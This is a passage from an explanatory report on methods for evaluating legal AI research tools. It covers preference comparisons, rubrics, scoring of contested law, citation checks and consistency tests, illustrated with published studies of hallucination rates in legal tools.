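The professors could also flag any answer as likely to harm a student's learning. On average, 3.53% of the professors who saw an AI answer flagged it, compared with 12.06% for an answer by another professor. Rates for individual authors ranged from 1% to 40%. This flag is useful because, unlike a choice between two answers, it can show that both are bad.

The study is good evidence that these professors would rather give students the AI answers than their colleagues' quick ones. It cannot show how the AI would compare with a professor who had an hour and access to a library. It also offers little evidence on unsettled law, because the professors who wrote the 40 questions labelled only three as having no authority or conflicting authority, and only seven as depending on a vague standard.

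### What agreement among the professors can show

Salinas and colleagues go further and argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard. If the choices reflected only personal taste, the professors should agree no more than their common preference for AI answers requires. For each pair of answers, they calculated p, the share of professors who preferred the AI answer, and took |1 − 2p| as the lowest possible level of agreement. They compared this minimum with how often two professors actually agreed. Average agreement was between 65% and 77%, depending on the type of question, and was well above the minimum for most questions.

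This test is too easy to pass, because by the study's own formulas agreement can never fall below the minimum. If four judges split two against two, the minimum is zero, but two of the six possible pairs of judges agree, so the observed agreement is one third. Even judges who tossed coins would appear to share a standard, because with four of them judging each pair of answers, agreement would average 50% and the minimum would average 37.5%.

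A fairer benchmark is the agreement expected by chance, which Cohen's kappa also uses. If each judge independently picks Gemini's answer 76% of the time, two judges will agree about 63% of the time. The professors agreed about 65% of the time on doctrine and on invented facts, which is barely higher. They agreed 68% of the time on cases and code and 77% on policy, and only the policy figure is clearly above the benchmark.

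The same calculation for JudgmentBench shows no extra agreement at all. Lawyers who independently pick the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time should agree in 55.7% of cases, and they agreed in 55.3%. (They usually saw different versions of the answers, however, which may have lowered their agreement.)

Salinas and colleagues have some better evidence that the professors shared a standard. Professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over the AI's if the other professors also rated that colleague's answers highly. So they were responding to something in common, but we can't tell from this whether it was legal quality.

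Length is one possible reason the AI answers won. The researchers measured seven features of the writing and tested which ones predicted the winner. Length was the strongest predictor, even though they had told the AI systems to write about as much as the professors. When the other features were equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about a 65% chance of winning. A confident tone, which a later section discusses, had no clear effect. The AI answers won more often than the seven features together predicted, so length and style probably don't explain the whole advantage. The rest could come from better legal content or from some quality of the writing that the researchers did not measure.

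The larger problem is that the study measured correctness only by the professors' opinion, so a mistaken belief that most of them shared would not show up in the win rates or the harm flags. The professors who wrote the 40 questions had labelled 24 of them as having a clear answer. The researchers could have checked the answers to those 24 against the cases and statutes and reported how often the professors preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Any tester who uses comparisons can add this check for questions that have a clear answer.

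### Keeping each lawyer's preferences separate

Guha's *LegalBench2*, announced in September 2026, would use side-by-side comparisons for a much wider range of work, including business deals, litigation, arbitration and free legal help for people who cannot afford a lawyer. Several attorneys compare the answers to each task. The benchmark is intended for building and testing AI judges that predict attorneys' preferences, training models with those judges, and giving each attorney a personal ranking of AI systems.

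The project's website, LegalBench V2, gives an example that compares two summaries of a court opinion written for a litigator. Both state the holding, but one puts it after two paragraphs of procedural history and omits the limits the court placed on its ruling. The other begins with the holding and points out a fact that limits its reach. The task sets a maximum of 300 words, which reduces the influence of length.

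Personal rankings make sense when lawyers legitimately want different things. Suppose one lawyer likes aggressive contract clauses and prefers system A to system B 80% of the time, while another likes cautious ones and prefers A only 20% of the time. The average is 50%, which makes the systems look interchangeable when they aren't for either lawyer. But personal rankings take more work, because each lawyer has to make many comparisons. Even with 100 comparisons from one lawyer, the margin of error for a win rate near 50% is about ten percentage points.

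Personal rankings can also treat a lawyer's mistakes as preferences. A lawyer who doesn't know about West Virginia's food stamp provision will prefer answers that deny it exists, and a personal ranking would reward systems for giving those answers. A tester should therefore determine separately what the law says before treating the remaining differences as taste.

### When to use each method and when to combine them

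A rubric works better than side-by-side comparison when the tester can list what a good answer must contain, or needs to know whether a system is good enough to use. It also shows where a system loses points. A developer learns more about what to fix from finding that a system misses filing deadlines in a third of its memos than from finding that it loses 60% of its comparisons.

Side-by-side comparison suits work for which the criteria of quality are hard to list in advance, such as a persuasive brief or a negotiating strategy. It is also good for choosing between two products, or two versions of one product, because only the difference between them matters.

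Before using a rubric, the tester should try it on a few answers that experts agree differ clearly in quality. If the answers get similar scores, the rubric is probably missing something. The tester can look for what is missing by asking the lawyers who compare answers side by side to write down the reason for each choice, then turning the most frequent reasons into new criteria. A criterion that every answer meets won't help rank systems, but it may be worth keeping if it is a minimum requirement.

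With comparisons, the tester should always report how often the longer answer won. The simplest precaution is to set the same word limit for every system. If lengths still vary, the tester can add them to the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + b × ln(length of A / length of B)))

The software estimates b, the effect of length, together with the strengths, so the strengths compare the systems as if their answers were equally long. This adjustment may also remove some real quality if longer answers are better because they cover more. It fails if one system's answers are always longer by a similar proportion, because the software then can't separate the effect of length from the difference in strength. In that case the tester needs some pairs in which the usual length difference is reversed, as in JudgmentBench.

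For most legal products, it is best to use a short rubric to check for serious legal errors and then compare the answers that pass side by side. Suppose two systems answer 100 questions. System A makes a serious error on 15 of them and system B on 5, with 3 questions in both groups. That leaves 83 questions on which both answers pass, and lawyers prefer A's answer on 50 of them, or about 60%. The tester should report both results. A writes the better answer more often when neither system makes a serious error, but it makes serious errors three times as often as B. If the lawyers had compared all 100 pairs without checking the law, they might have preferred A overall.

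## Scoring answers when the law is unsettled

A check for serious legal errors works only if the tester can say what counts as an error. On contested and open questions, the tester often can't, but still has to score the answers. The tester could look for a single right answer, accept either answer, predict what a court would do, follow the majority of experts, compare each answer with the full spread of expert opinion, or credit any defensible answer that reports the dispute.

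The choice of scoring method can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose ten lawyers research a contested question and seven answer "yes". System A answers "yes" with 99% confidence, and system B with 70%. Some of these methods rank A higher, and others rank B higher.

### Whether a disputed question has a right answer

In *No Right Answer?* (1978), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Few legislators considered the question when they voted, and they are now divided too. Dworkin argued that the question may well still have a right answer.

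Lawyers talk as if every contract is either valid, so that judges have a duty to enforce it, or not valid, so that they have a duty to refuse. Dworkin answered two objections to this view. The first is that there is a third category in between, just as a man who is neither young nor old may be middle-aged. Dworkin replied that a legal system could create such a category, perhaps called an "inchoate" contract, which judges would be free to enforce or not. But lawyers use "not valid" to mean simply that a contract isn't valid, which leaves no room for a third category. The second objection is that neither description is true in borderline cases. Dworkin thought such cases would be extremely rare in a developed legal system. Disagreement alone does not prove that there is no answer, since people also disagree about whether Richard III murdered the princes.

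Oxford Law Blogs' *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (2024) calls this logical argument only a preliminary step, and it gives a judge no way to find the answer. Dworkin relied on political morality for that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism*, the judge looks for the moral principles that best justify past statutes and decisions taken together, and sets aside as mistakes any statutes or decisions that do not fit them. Guest's *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis* (2016) points out that the theory therefore depends on most moral questions having right answers too.

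A tester who follows Dworkin has a reason to keep experts working on a hard question, and can credit a system that finds a better argument than the seven lawyers did. But nobody can check the result. If a panel of experts chooses the answer, the key contains only the panel's opinion, and a system with a better argument for the other side loses points.

H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, took the opposite view of such cases. A rule forbidding vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates, bicycles or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its *penumbra*. In the penumbra, somebody has to make a decision that the rule does not dictate. The decision can still be rational, because there are better and worse reasons for treating roller skates as vehicles, but it does not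 follow logically from the rule.

On Hart's view, a grader should accept both "yes" and "no" in the penumbra and judge the reasons, so that a system isn't punished for a choice the law left open. But a grader who puts every disputed question in the penumbra will excuse plain mistakes. The grader also can't find the penumbra just by reading the rule. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) recounts an objection by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who asked about a truck in perfect working order used as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule excludes it without asking what the rule is for.

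Evidence about how often lawyers disagree will not settle the argument between Dworkin and Hart. Dworkin saw deep disagreement throughout the law, but critics replied that many of those disputes could be about cases the rules don't resolve. Neither view gives the tester an answer key, since even Dworkin accepted that a right answer can remain uncertain and controversial.

### Predicting a court

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes proposed a test that produces an answer key. He looked at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who does not care about ethics but wants to stay out of jail and avoid paying damages. This man only needs to know what the courts are likely to do, and Holmes defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He also thought people were wrong to treat a judge's dissent as a sign that one side was "not doing their sums right".

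A tester can follow Holmes by asking systems to forecast pending cases and scoring the forecasts once the cases are decided. This method suits clients deciding whether to sue or settle, but not a judge, who wants to know how to decide rather than what judges usually do. It also rewards non-legal knowledge. For the asylum claims in Fischman's study, a good forecast would depend heavily on which judge heard the case.

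Old cases make a poor test of prediction because a model may remember how they ended. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with a dissent, by giving them the facts and the central yes/no question. The models' answers matched the Court's in 91% of cases on average, while always choosing the more common answer would have matched only 57%. The researchers attribute the high match rate mostly to recall. Testers should therefore use cases decided after the model's training ended.

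The tester also has to specify the court. Suppose judges divide 70 to 30 like the lawyers and vote independently. A single judge then says "yes" 70% of the time, a panel of three 78% of the time, and a court of nine 90% of the time. The best forecast for the nine-judge court is therefore 90%, well above the lawyers' 70%.

If the Supreme Court resolves the circuit split on foreign commerce, its ruling will show which forecasts were correct, but not that the losing side made a legal error. Hart could say that the Court made a choice the law had left open. Dworkin would say that one side was wrong all along, but that the Court might have adopted the wrong side's view.

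### Counting the experts

Using the majority view as the key takes little work, and other testers can repeat it. If lawyers make mistakes independently, the majority is also more reliable than any one of them. But majority scoring treats a 7–3 split like a unanimous vote. It marks systems A and B equally correct and a well-argued "no" wrong. It can also put a common mistake in the key, as would have happened with the tax preparers who left out the waitress's tips.

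A tester who keeps all ten votes can compare each system's confidence with them. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the system gave to "yes", and o is 1 if the answer was "yes" and 0 if it was "no". A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

To score against the spread, compare p with each lawyer's answer and take the average. System A gets 0.01² = 0.0001 from each of the seven who said "yes" and 0.99² = 0.9801 from each of the three who said "no":

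0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.9801 = 0.294

System B gets

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.210

The general formula shows why B does better. If a share q of the lawyers say "yes",

average Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term depends only on how divided the lawyers are. The second term is zero when the system's probability for an answer equals the share of lawyers who chose it, so the best possible score here is 0.210.

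The ranking changes when the tester scores the same two answers in other ways:

| What the tester compares the answer with | System A (99%) | System B (70%) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single right answer, which is "yes" | 0.0001 | 0.09 | A |
| A single right answer, which is "no" | 0.98 | 0.49 | B |
| The majority, marked only right or wrong | Correct | Correct | Tie |
| The spread of the ten lawyers | 0.294 | 0.210 | B |
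| A nine-judge court that says "yes" 90% of the time | 0.097 | 0.130 | A |

Scoring against the spread of votes rewards a system for recognizing doubt, but it treats every vote as a legitimate opinion. If the three lawyers who said "no" overlooked a statute, B gets credit for matching their mistake, so adjudication has to come before scoring. The score also ignores which side an answer supports. A system that gave "yes" a probability of 41%, and so leaned towards "no", would get the same 0.294 as A.

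A 7–3 split also doesn't mean that "yes" has a 70% chance of being right. Suppose that there is one right answer, that "yes" and "no" seemed equally likely at first, and that each lawyer independently has a 60% chance of finding the right answer. A 7–3 split then gives "yes" about an 84% chance of being right. If each lawyer has a 70% chance, that rises to 97%, which is much closer to A's confidence than to B's. Real lawyers share textbooks and habits of thought, so their votes aren't fully independent and should count for less than they do in this calculation.

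Ten votes are also a small sample, so the share of all similarly trained lawyers who would say "yes" could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. Asking the lawyers for probabilities gives more information than asking for votes. If the seven who voted "yes" are each only 55% confident and the other three put the probability of "yes" at 5%, the average is 40%, which favors "no" even though most of the lawyers voted "yes".

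### Comparing models with divided experts

Votes on courts with several judges already show how legal experts divide on a question. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected the votes of judges at the European Court of Human Rights on 17,604 claims that a state had violated a particular article of the European Convention. Only about 7% of the votes were split, and only one of the seven judges dissented in about 60% of the split Chamber votes.

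The researchers trained LegalBERT, a small language model from 2020, to predict from the facts whether the court found a violation. They compared its probabilities with the judges' votes on 1,463 unanimous claims and 112 split ones. They also tried two remedies: training the model on the vote shares instead of the verdicts, and moving all its probabilities towards 50%.

| | Unanimous votes | Split votes |
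|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predictions (F1, out of 100) | 69.3 | 53.7 |
| Average gap from the judges' vote share | 25.1 points | 41.0 points |
| Gap after training on vote shares | 24.7 points | 40.7 points |
| Gap after moving all probabilities towards 50% | 37.2 points | 28.3 points |

Cases that split the judges were harder for the model on average, but among those cases, difficulty was almost unrelated to how divided the judges were (a correlation of −0.07). Training the model on vote shares barely helped. Lowering its confidence on every case brought it closer to the judges when they disagreed but further from them when they were unanimous.

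That last remedy did improve the model's *calibration*, which is how closely its confidence matched how often it was right about the verdict. Its average calibration error fell from 23.8 to 3.0 points, but its average gap from the judges' votes on all claims grew from 26.2 to 36.6. The two measures conflict because a probability of 70% can mean either "judges would divide on this" or "judges would agree, but I may have the wrong answer". A tester should therefore ask a system for both its confidence in its own answer and the share of competent lawyers it expects to agree.

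LegalBERT is far weaker than current models, so the study is better evidence about the measures than about what AI can do today. Zheng and colleagues tested newer models on a different task that included an option for uncertainty. Three people with legal training read the majority opinion and the dissent in each of 110 Supreme Court cases. For each opinion, they answered fourteen questions about the judge's approach, such as whether it follows a law's text or its purpose. They could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.474, and the researchers kept all three sets of answers.

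The most common mismatch between a model and an annotator, both on average and for seven of the ten models, was that the annotator chose a side and the model answered "hard to say". For GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the most common mismatch was choosing the opposite side, which answering "hard to say" less often would not fix. Every model answered "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they agreed, and more often still when all three gave different answers.

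Zheng and colleagues suggest that most of the models' errors are mild. That is reasonable when the annotators were divided, but answering "hard to say" is a real failure when all three read the opinion the same way. The answer key also depends on how the tester combines the annotators' answers. If two say "text" and one says "purpose", the majority answer is "text". The researchers also tried a key that accepts only unanimous answers, which marks the same item "hard to say". The questions are about how judges reason, so the results may not carry over to questions about what the law is.

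### A template for contested questions

The remaining option is to credit any defensible answer that reports the dispute. German law examiners already have to accept a well-argued defensible solution, and a client with a contested problem needs to know about both sides. The weakness of this method is that graders may disagree about what is defensible, and a vague survey of opinions can pass for a good answer. A rubric with a fixed set of criteria reduces both problems. Here it is for the question of whether Congress has more power over foreign commerce than over commerce among the states, in a circuit that has not ruled on it:

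| Criterion | Points | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| States the dispute | 1 | Federal appeals courts disagree, and this circuit has not decided |
| Gives the best authority on each side | 2 + 2 | The Third Circuit's decision for "yes" and the Sixth Circuit's for "no" |
| Says which view is likelier and why | 4 | A conclusion, and a reason that deals with the opposing decision |
| Names the facts that would change the answer | 1 | For example, that the case belongs in the Third Circuit, where the question is settled |

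An answer that says "yes" and relies only on the Third Circuit's decision gets 2 points for the authority and perhaps 2 of the 4 points for its conclusion, for a total of 4 out of 10. An answer that says only "Courts disagree, so consult a lawyer" gets 1 point. An answer that covers everything else but reaches no conclusion gets 6. A complete answer can earn all 10 points whether it concludes "yes" or "no".

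The conclusion is worth the most points because a lawyer advising a client must do more than describe the dispute. The tester can also ask the system for a probability and publish a separate Brier score comparing that probability with the spread of the lawyers' answers. This would show whether a system that argues well tends to overstate its case.

When a legal question is open, the best authority on each side is the most closely related statute or a comparable decision. Someone asking whether the EU AI Act's exception for a "preparatory task" covers a program that proposes exam grades needs the wording of the exception and the strongest readings for and against covering the program.

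Graders should also check that the facts in an answer come from the question. *LegalScope* (2026) had models argue for an assigned side in real cases. The answers were often fluent and cited plausible rules, but they relied on an overly broad rule, left out a condition or invented facts. In one case, answers defending the refusal of a second appraisal made up details about the appraisal and still kept most of their points for citations and argument. An AI judge's scores for individual answers correlated much less with lawyers' scores on this task (0.31) than on exam questions (0.91), so lawyers should grade at least a sample of the contested items.

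### Hedging on settled questions

One objection is that systems will learn to call everything disputed. A person who asks how long they have to appeal a federal civil judgment needs to be told "30 days", and an answer that invents a disagreement among courts could make them miss the deadline.

Scoring against the spread already penalizes this if the test includes enough settled questions. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are settled, with all ten lawyers in agreement, and the other 20 split them 7 to 3. Three systems always favor the majority's answer but differ in their confidence:

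| | Settled questions | Contested questions | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 99% confident | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.059 |
| Always 70% confident | 0.09 | 0.210 | 0.114 |
| 99% on settled questions, 70% on contested ones | 0.0001 | 0.210 | 0.042 |

The system that always hedges does worst, but it would beat the system that is always confident if contested questions made up more than about 52% of the test. Because the average depends so much on this mix, the tester should publish separate scores for settled and contested questions.

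The template needs a similar safeguard. The tester should decide which questions are contested before seeing any system's answers, mix them with settled ones, and not tell the systems which are which. Graders score the settled questions with an ordinary rubric that deducts points for claiming a dispute that does not exist. Obscure questions need the most care, because if the tester mistakes a settled one for a contested one, a system that hedges will outscore one that found the statute answering it.

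## Checking citations, reasoning and consistency

A grader can check an AI tool's citations and consistency without an answer key, even on obscure, contested or open questions. For example, Westlaw AI cited four provisions when asked whether Alaska may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. A grader who does not know the answer can still look up those provisions and see that none of them grants the power. The grader can also reword the question, ask it again and see whether the answer changes.

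### Five checks on a citation

The grader first checks that the cited authority exists. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. They also gave 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models from 2023 to 2025 and looked for citations to cases that did not exist or had a different name. The rate of such citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. All eight models are now outdated, but the figures show that newer models don't always invent fewer cases.

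Looking up a citation is quick, but the grader has to check the case name as well as the number. The citation 995 F.2d 348 belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so an answer that attaches it to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* is wrong. A failed search doesn't prove that a case is invented. CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, returned nothing for 132 genuine citations in the test set that Liu and colleagues built.

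Next, the grader opens the source and looks for the claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took genuine citations and changed only the page number. One original citation used page 364 of a securities case about a casino to support the point that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and quoted words that are not on that page. The fourteen AI setups in the study caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of wrong pages in court opinions. A wrong page is a minor fault if the claim appears elsewhere in the case, so the grader should search the rest of the opinion before calling the claim unsupported.

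Experts don't always agree on whether a page supports a claim. In Verma's study, three legal analysts separately judged ten citations from court opinions and ten from legal briefs. They were unanimous on nine of the citations from opinions and eight of those from briefs.

An answer can also misidentify who is speaking in the cited passage. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that Westlaw's research tool credited a court with recognizing the property rights of players in the online game Second Life. The passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Other claims, such as that a court declined to consider a certain defense, have no passage to look up. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a benchmark of true and false statements about court decisions, includes invented claims of this kind. A grader can rule them out only by reading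 the whole decision.

The third check is whether the cited authority applies in the right jurisdiction and on the right date. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about a deadline under a bankruptcy rule, its answer cited a case about deadlines in the tax court. A grader can catch some of these errors without opening a source. For example, an answer from Westlaw's tool included the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Other errors look like careful hedging. In an answer from Lexis+ AI, a question about retaliation for taking family leave was listed as unsettled in the Eleventh Circuit, but the circuit had a controlling decision, and the rulings cited against it were older and came from lower courts. Under the template for contested questions, a grader who skipped this check might have given the answer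 points for reporting a dispute.

Then the grader checks that the authority is still *good law*, meaning that no court has overruled it and no legislature has repealed it. Commercial databases flag overruled cases, but CourtListener does not. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, citing the decision in which the state's supreme court struck it down. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect the tool was leaving out citations that its database had flagged. A grader should therefore be especially suspicious of an important claim with no citation.

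Finally, the grader assumes that the cited sources are all sound and checks whether the conclusion follows from them. This takes careful reading but no further research. The Alaska answer fails this test too, because its conclusion does not follow from its four reasons.

### One answer through all five

Suppose the question is about a traffic stop in California today. Magesh and colleagues received an answer from Lexis+ AI that if a driver cannot produce identification, the police may search the places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. The answer described *Arturo D.* as upholding such a search and cited *People v. Lopez*, 8 Cal. 5th 353.

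| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | Pass | Both are real decisions |
| Does it support the claim? | Fail | *Lopez* rejects the rule that the answer cites it for |
| Does it apply in this place and on this date? | Pass | *Lopez* is a decision of California's highest court, and the stop took place after it |
| Is it still good law? | Fail | *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* |
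| Does the conclusion follow? | Pass | The police could make the search if *Arturo D.* were still good law |

A grader who only clicked the link would find a real California case on the right subject. One who searched the case for "Arturo D." might stop at a description of the old rule and approve the answer. A grader would have to read as far as the court's decision to see the problem.

In this example the checks also show that the answer is wrong, because the case cited for the old rule is the one that abolished it. Often the checks can't show whether an answer is wrong. The Alaska answer's citations all fail, but that alone doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

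### Commercial research tools in 2024

The 33% error rate that Thomson Reuters disputed comes from a study by Magesh and colleagues. The study tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, on 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not pick ones they knew the tools would get wrong. Of the questions, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 had a false premise. One false-premise question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

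Graders first decided whether an answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal. If it was correct, they also checked its groundedness. Here is how the definitions apply to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
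| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Not assessed | Hallucinated |
| Declines to answer | Refusal | Not assessed | Incomplete |

A "hallucination" here is any false statement or any false claim that a source supports a statement. Companies have used narrower definitions. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, by Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues at Thomson Reuters (2024), calls an answer grounded if it fits the sources the tool retrieved. An answer that accurately repeats an overruled decision can meet that definition.

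| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, mainly because it so often gave incomplete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, about half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

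Westlaw's rate is high partly because its answers are long, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, an answer with five statements has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with ten has a 26% chance. Testers should therefore also report the share of individual statements that are false.

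To measure agreement, a fourth person, who had seen only the written instructions, regraded 48 of the answers. This grader gave the same final label to 41 (85.4%), for a kappa of 0.77. That is good for legal work, though with so few answers the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 73% to 93%.

These results are old, because the researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024, and Lexis+ AI was already changing during the study. They also chose difficult questions on purpose, so the rates don't show how often lawyers met errors in everyday use. The LaborBench comparison is newer, but it covers only yes/no answers about one field of state law, so we cannot tell from the two studies whether the tools have improved.

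### Scoring the answer and its sources separately

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT in July 2025. Law firms supplied about 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers from another firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing its source. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, authoritativeness (whether the answer cites relevant and valid sources) for 40%, and clear presentation for 10%.

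The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. When the products gave an answer, the legal ones were about as accurate (78% to 81%) as ChatGPT (80%). But the legal products scored six points higher on authoritativeness, a difference that grading accuracy alone would have missed.

The lawyers' 69% probably understates their knowledge of the law, because their shorter answers lost points for leaving out parts of the reference answer. On a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofits, they scored 18% for an answer that did not explain the exceptions. Vendors could also withdraw their products before publication, which may have kept weak results out of the report. At least one participant is a Vals AI customer.

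The combined score is hard to interpret by itself. A correct, well-written answer with no citations gets 50 + 10 = 60%, while a wrong but well-written answer that cites all the right sources gets 40 + 10 = 50%. A user would need to find sources for the first answer but correct the conclusion of the second.

The scoring guide is also lenient about outdated law. An answer whose sources include law that a legislature has amended or replaced can still get two of the three points for authoritativeness. Magesh and colleagues counted a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, and therefore counted the whole answer as a hallucination, though they acknowledge that such a case can help a lawyer begin research. If testers don't publish their rule for outdated sources, readers can't compare the results with anyone else's.

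### Right answers that rest on bad reasoning

An answer can be right for the wrong reason, as some of the tax preparers in the GAO's undercover visits showed. A grader can catch this by giving one mark for whether the conclusion is true and another for whether the reasoning is sound. Suppose 100 answers come out like this:

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| True conclusion | 60 | 20 |
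| False conclusion | 12 | 8 |

The system is 80% accurate, but a quarter of its right answers have unsound reasoning and give little assurance that it will get the next similar question right. The 12 answers in the lower left cell are wrong despite sound reasoning, so they need a different remedy. A system may reason well from every provision it found and still get West Virginia wrong because its search missed section 21A-6-17, in which case its developer should work on the search. On an open question, nobody can tell which row an answer belongs in, since that depends on whether the answer is right, but the grader can still judge whether the reasoning is sound.

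Even sound written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested whether six small models' answers depended on the precedents they cited. On a task about identifying a case's holding, swapping the precedent changed the answer in 0% to 22% of usable cases, depending on the model. On a second task, based on Supreme Court cases, it changed the answer in 30% to 70%. Each task had only 30 cases per model, but the results suggest that models sometimes cite precedents that did not affect their answers. A grader's marks for reasoning therefore assess the text that a lawyer would read and rely on, and are little evidence of how the model reached its answer.

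### Asking the question again

Consistency tests look at several answers together. The tester asks related questions whose correct answers must fit together in a known way, whatever those answers are:

| Test | First question | Second question | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | May Alaska deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits? | The same text | The same |
| Rephrase | The same | Does Alaska law let the state take overpaid food stamps out of unemployment benefits? | The same |
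| Ask the negation | The same | Is it true that Alaska may not make this deduction? | Opposite |
| Swap the parties | Tom sues Tim over their contract. Who should win? | Tim sues Tom on the same facts. Who should win? | The other name |
| Change an irrelevant fact | Is Tom's contract for a red bicycle valid? | Is it valid if the bicycle is blue? | The same |
| Change a fact in a known direction | Is an appeal filed 25 days after the judgment in time? | Is one filed after 20 days in time? | If the first is "yes", so is the second |

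Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed consistency checks for models whose answers people cannot mark, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. This is a form of *metamorphic testing*, in which software engineers run a program several times and check whether the results are consistent with each other. Even Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human, sometimes gave very different evaluations of a position and its mirror image.

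In one legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions from the records of 1,560 suspects, then decided again after each record was changed in ten ways that made it clearly better or worse. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. At least one of the two decisions must be wrong, and a grader can see this without knowing who deserved bail.

In another test, a small language model predicted from the facts of 500 cases whether a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording one randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only when the model's estimated probability of a violation was already close to 50%. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of "no violation". Both models are now outdated, but testers can reuse the method, and the second result shows that it is best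 to reword the facts that matter most to the answer.

Contradictions also give a minimum error rate, just as disagreements between two graders do. Suppose a tester asks 100 yes/no questions and their negations, and the system contradicts itself on 12 pairs. If each question has one right answer, at least 12 of the 200 answers (6%) are wrong.

If a system gives probabilities, those for a statement and its negation should add up to 100%. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 175 such pairs of questions about future events, and the totals were off by more than 20 percentage points for 10.9% of the pairs.

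Before attributing a changed answer to the wording, the tester should repeat the original question several times, since many systems' answers vary by chance. If a system gives the less common answer 5% of the time, asking twice will reveal the inconsistency only about one time in ten, while asking 20 times will reveal it about two times in three. A lawyer should also check that the rewording hasn't changed the meaning of the question. Replacing "may the state deduct" with "does the state deduct" turns a question about legal power into one about practice, so different answers could both be right.

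### Contradictions on contested questions

For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarized the facts and the best arguments for each side in 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They asked three models who should win each case, repeating the question 20 times per model with identical text and settings meant to remove randomness. Claude 3.5 named different winners in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. Newer models may be more stable.

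A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers and found none of the analyses unsound. The models had weighed the same arguments differently each time. As *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out, several answers may be viable when a question allows more than one legal approach, so neither conclusion has to contain a legal error. The system is still at fault because a user who asks only once sees one conclusion, with no sign that a second attempt might reach the opposite one. Testers should therefore report contradictions on contested questions separately and leave them out of the minimum error rate.

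### Consistent but wrong

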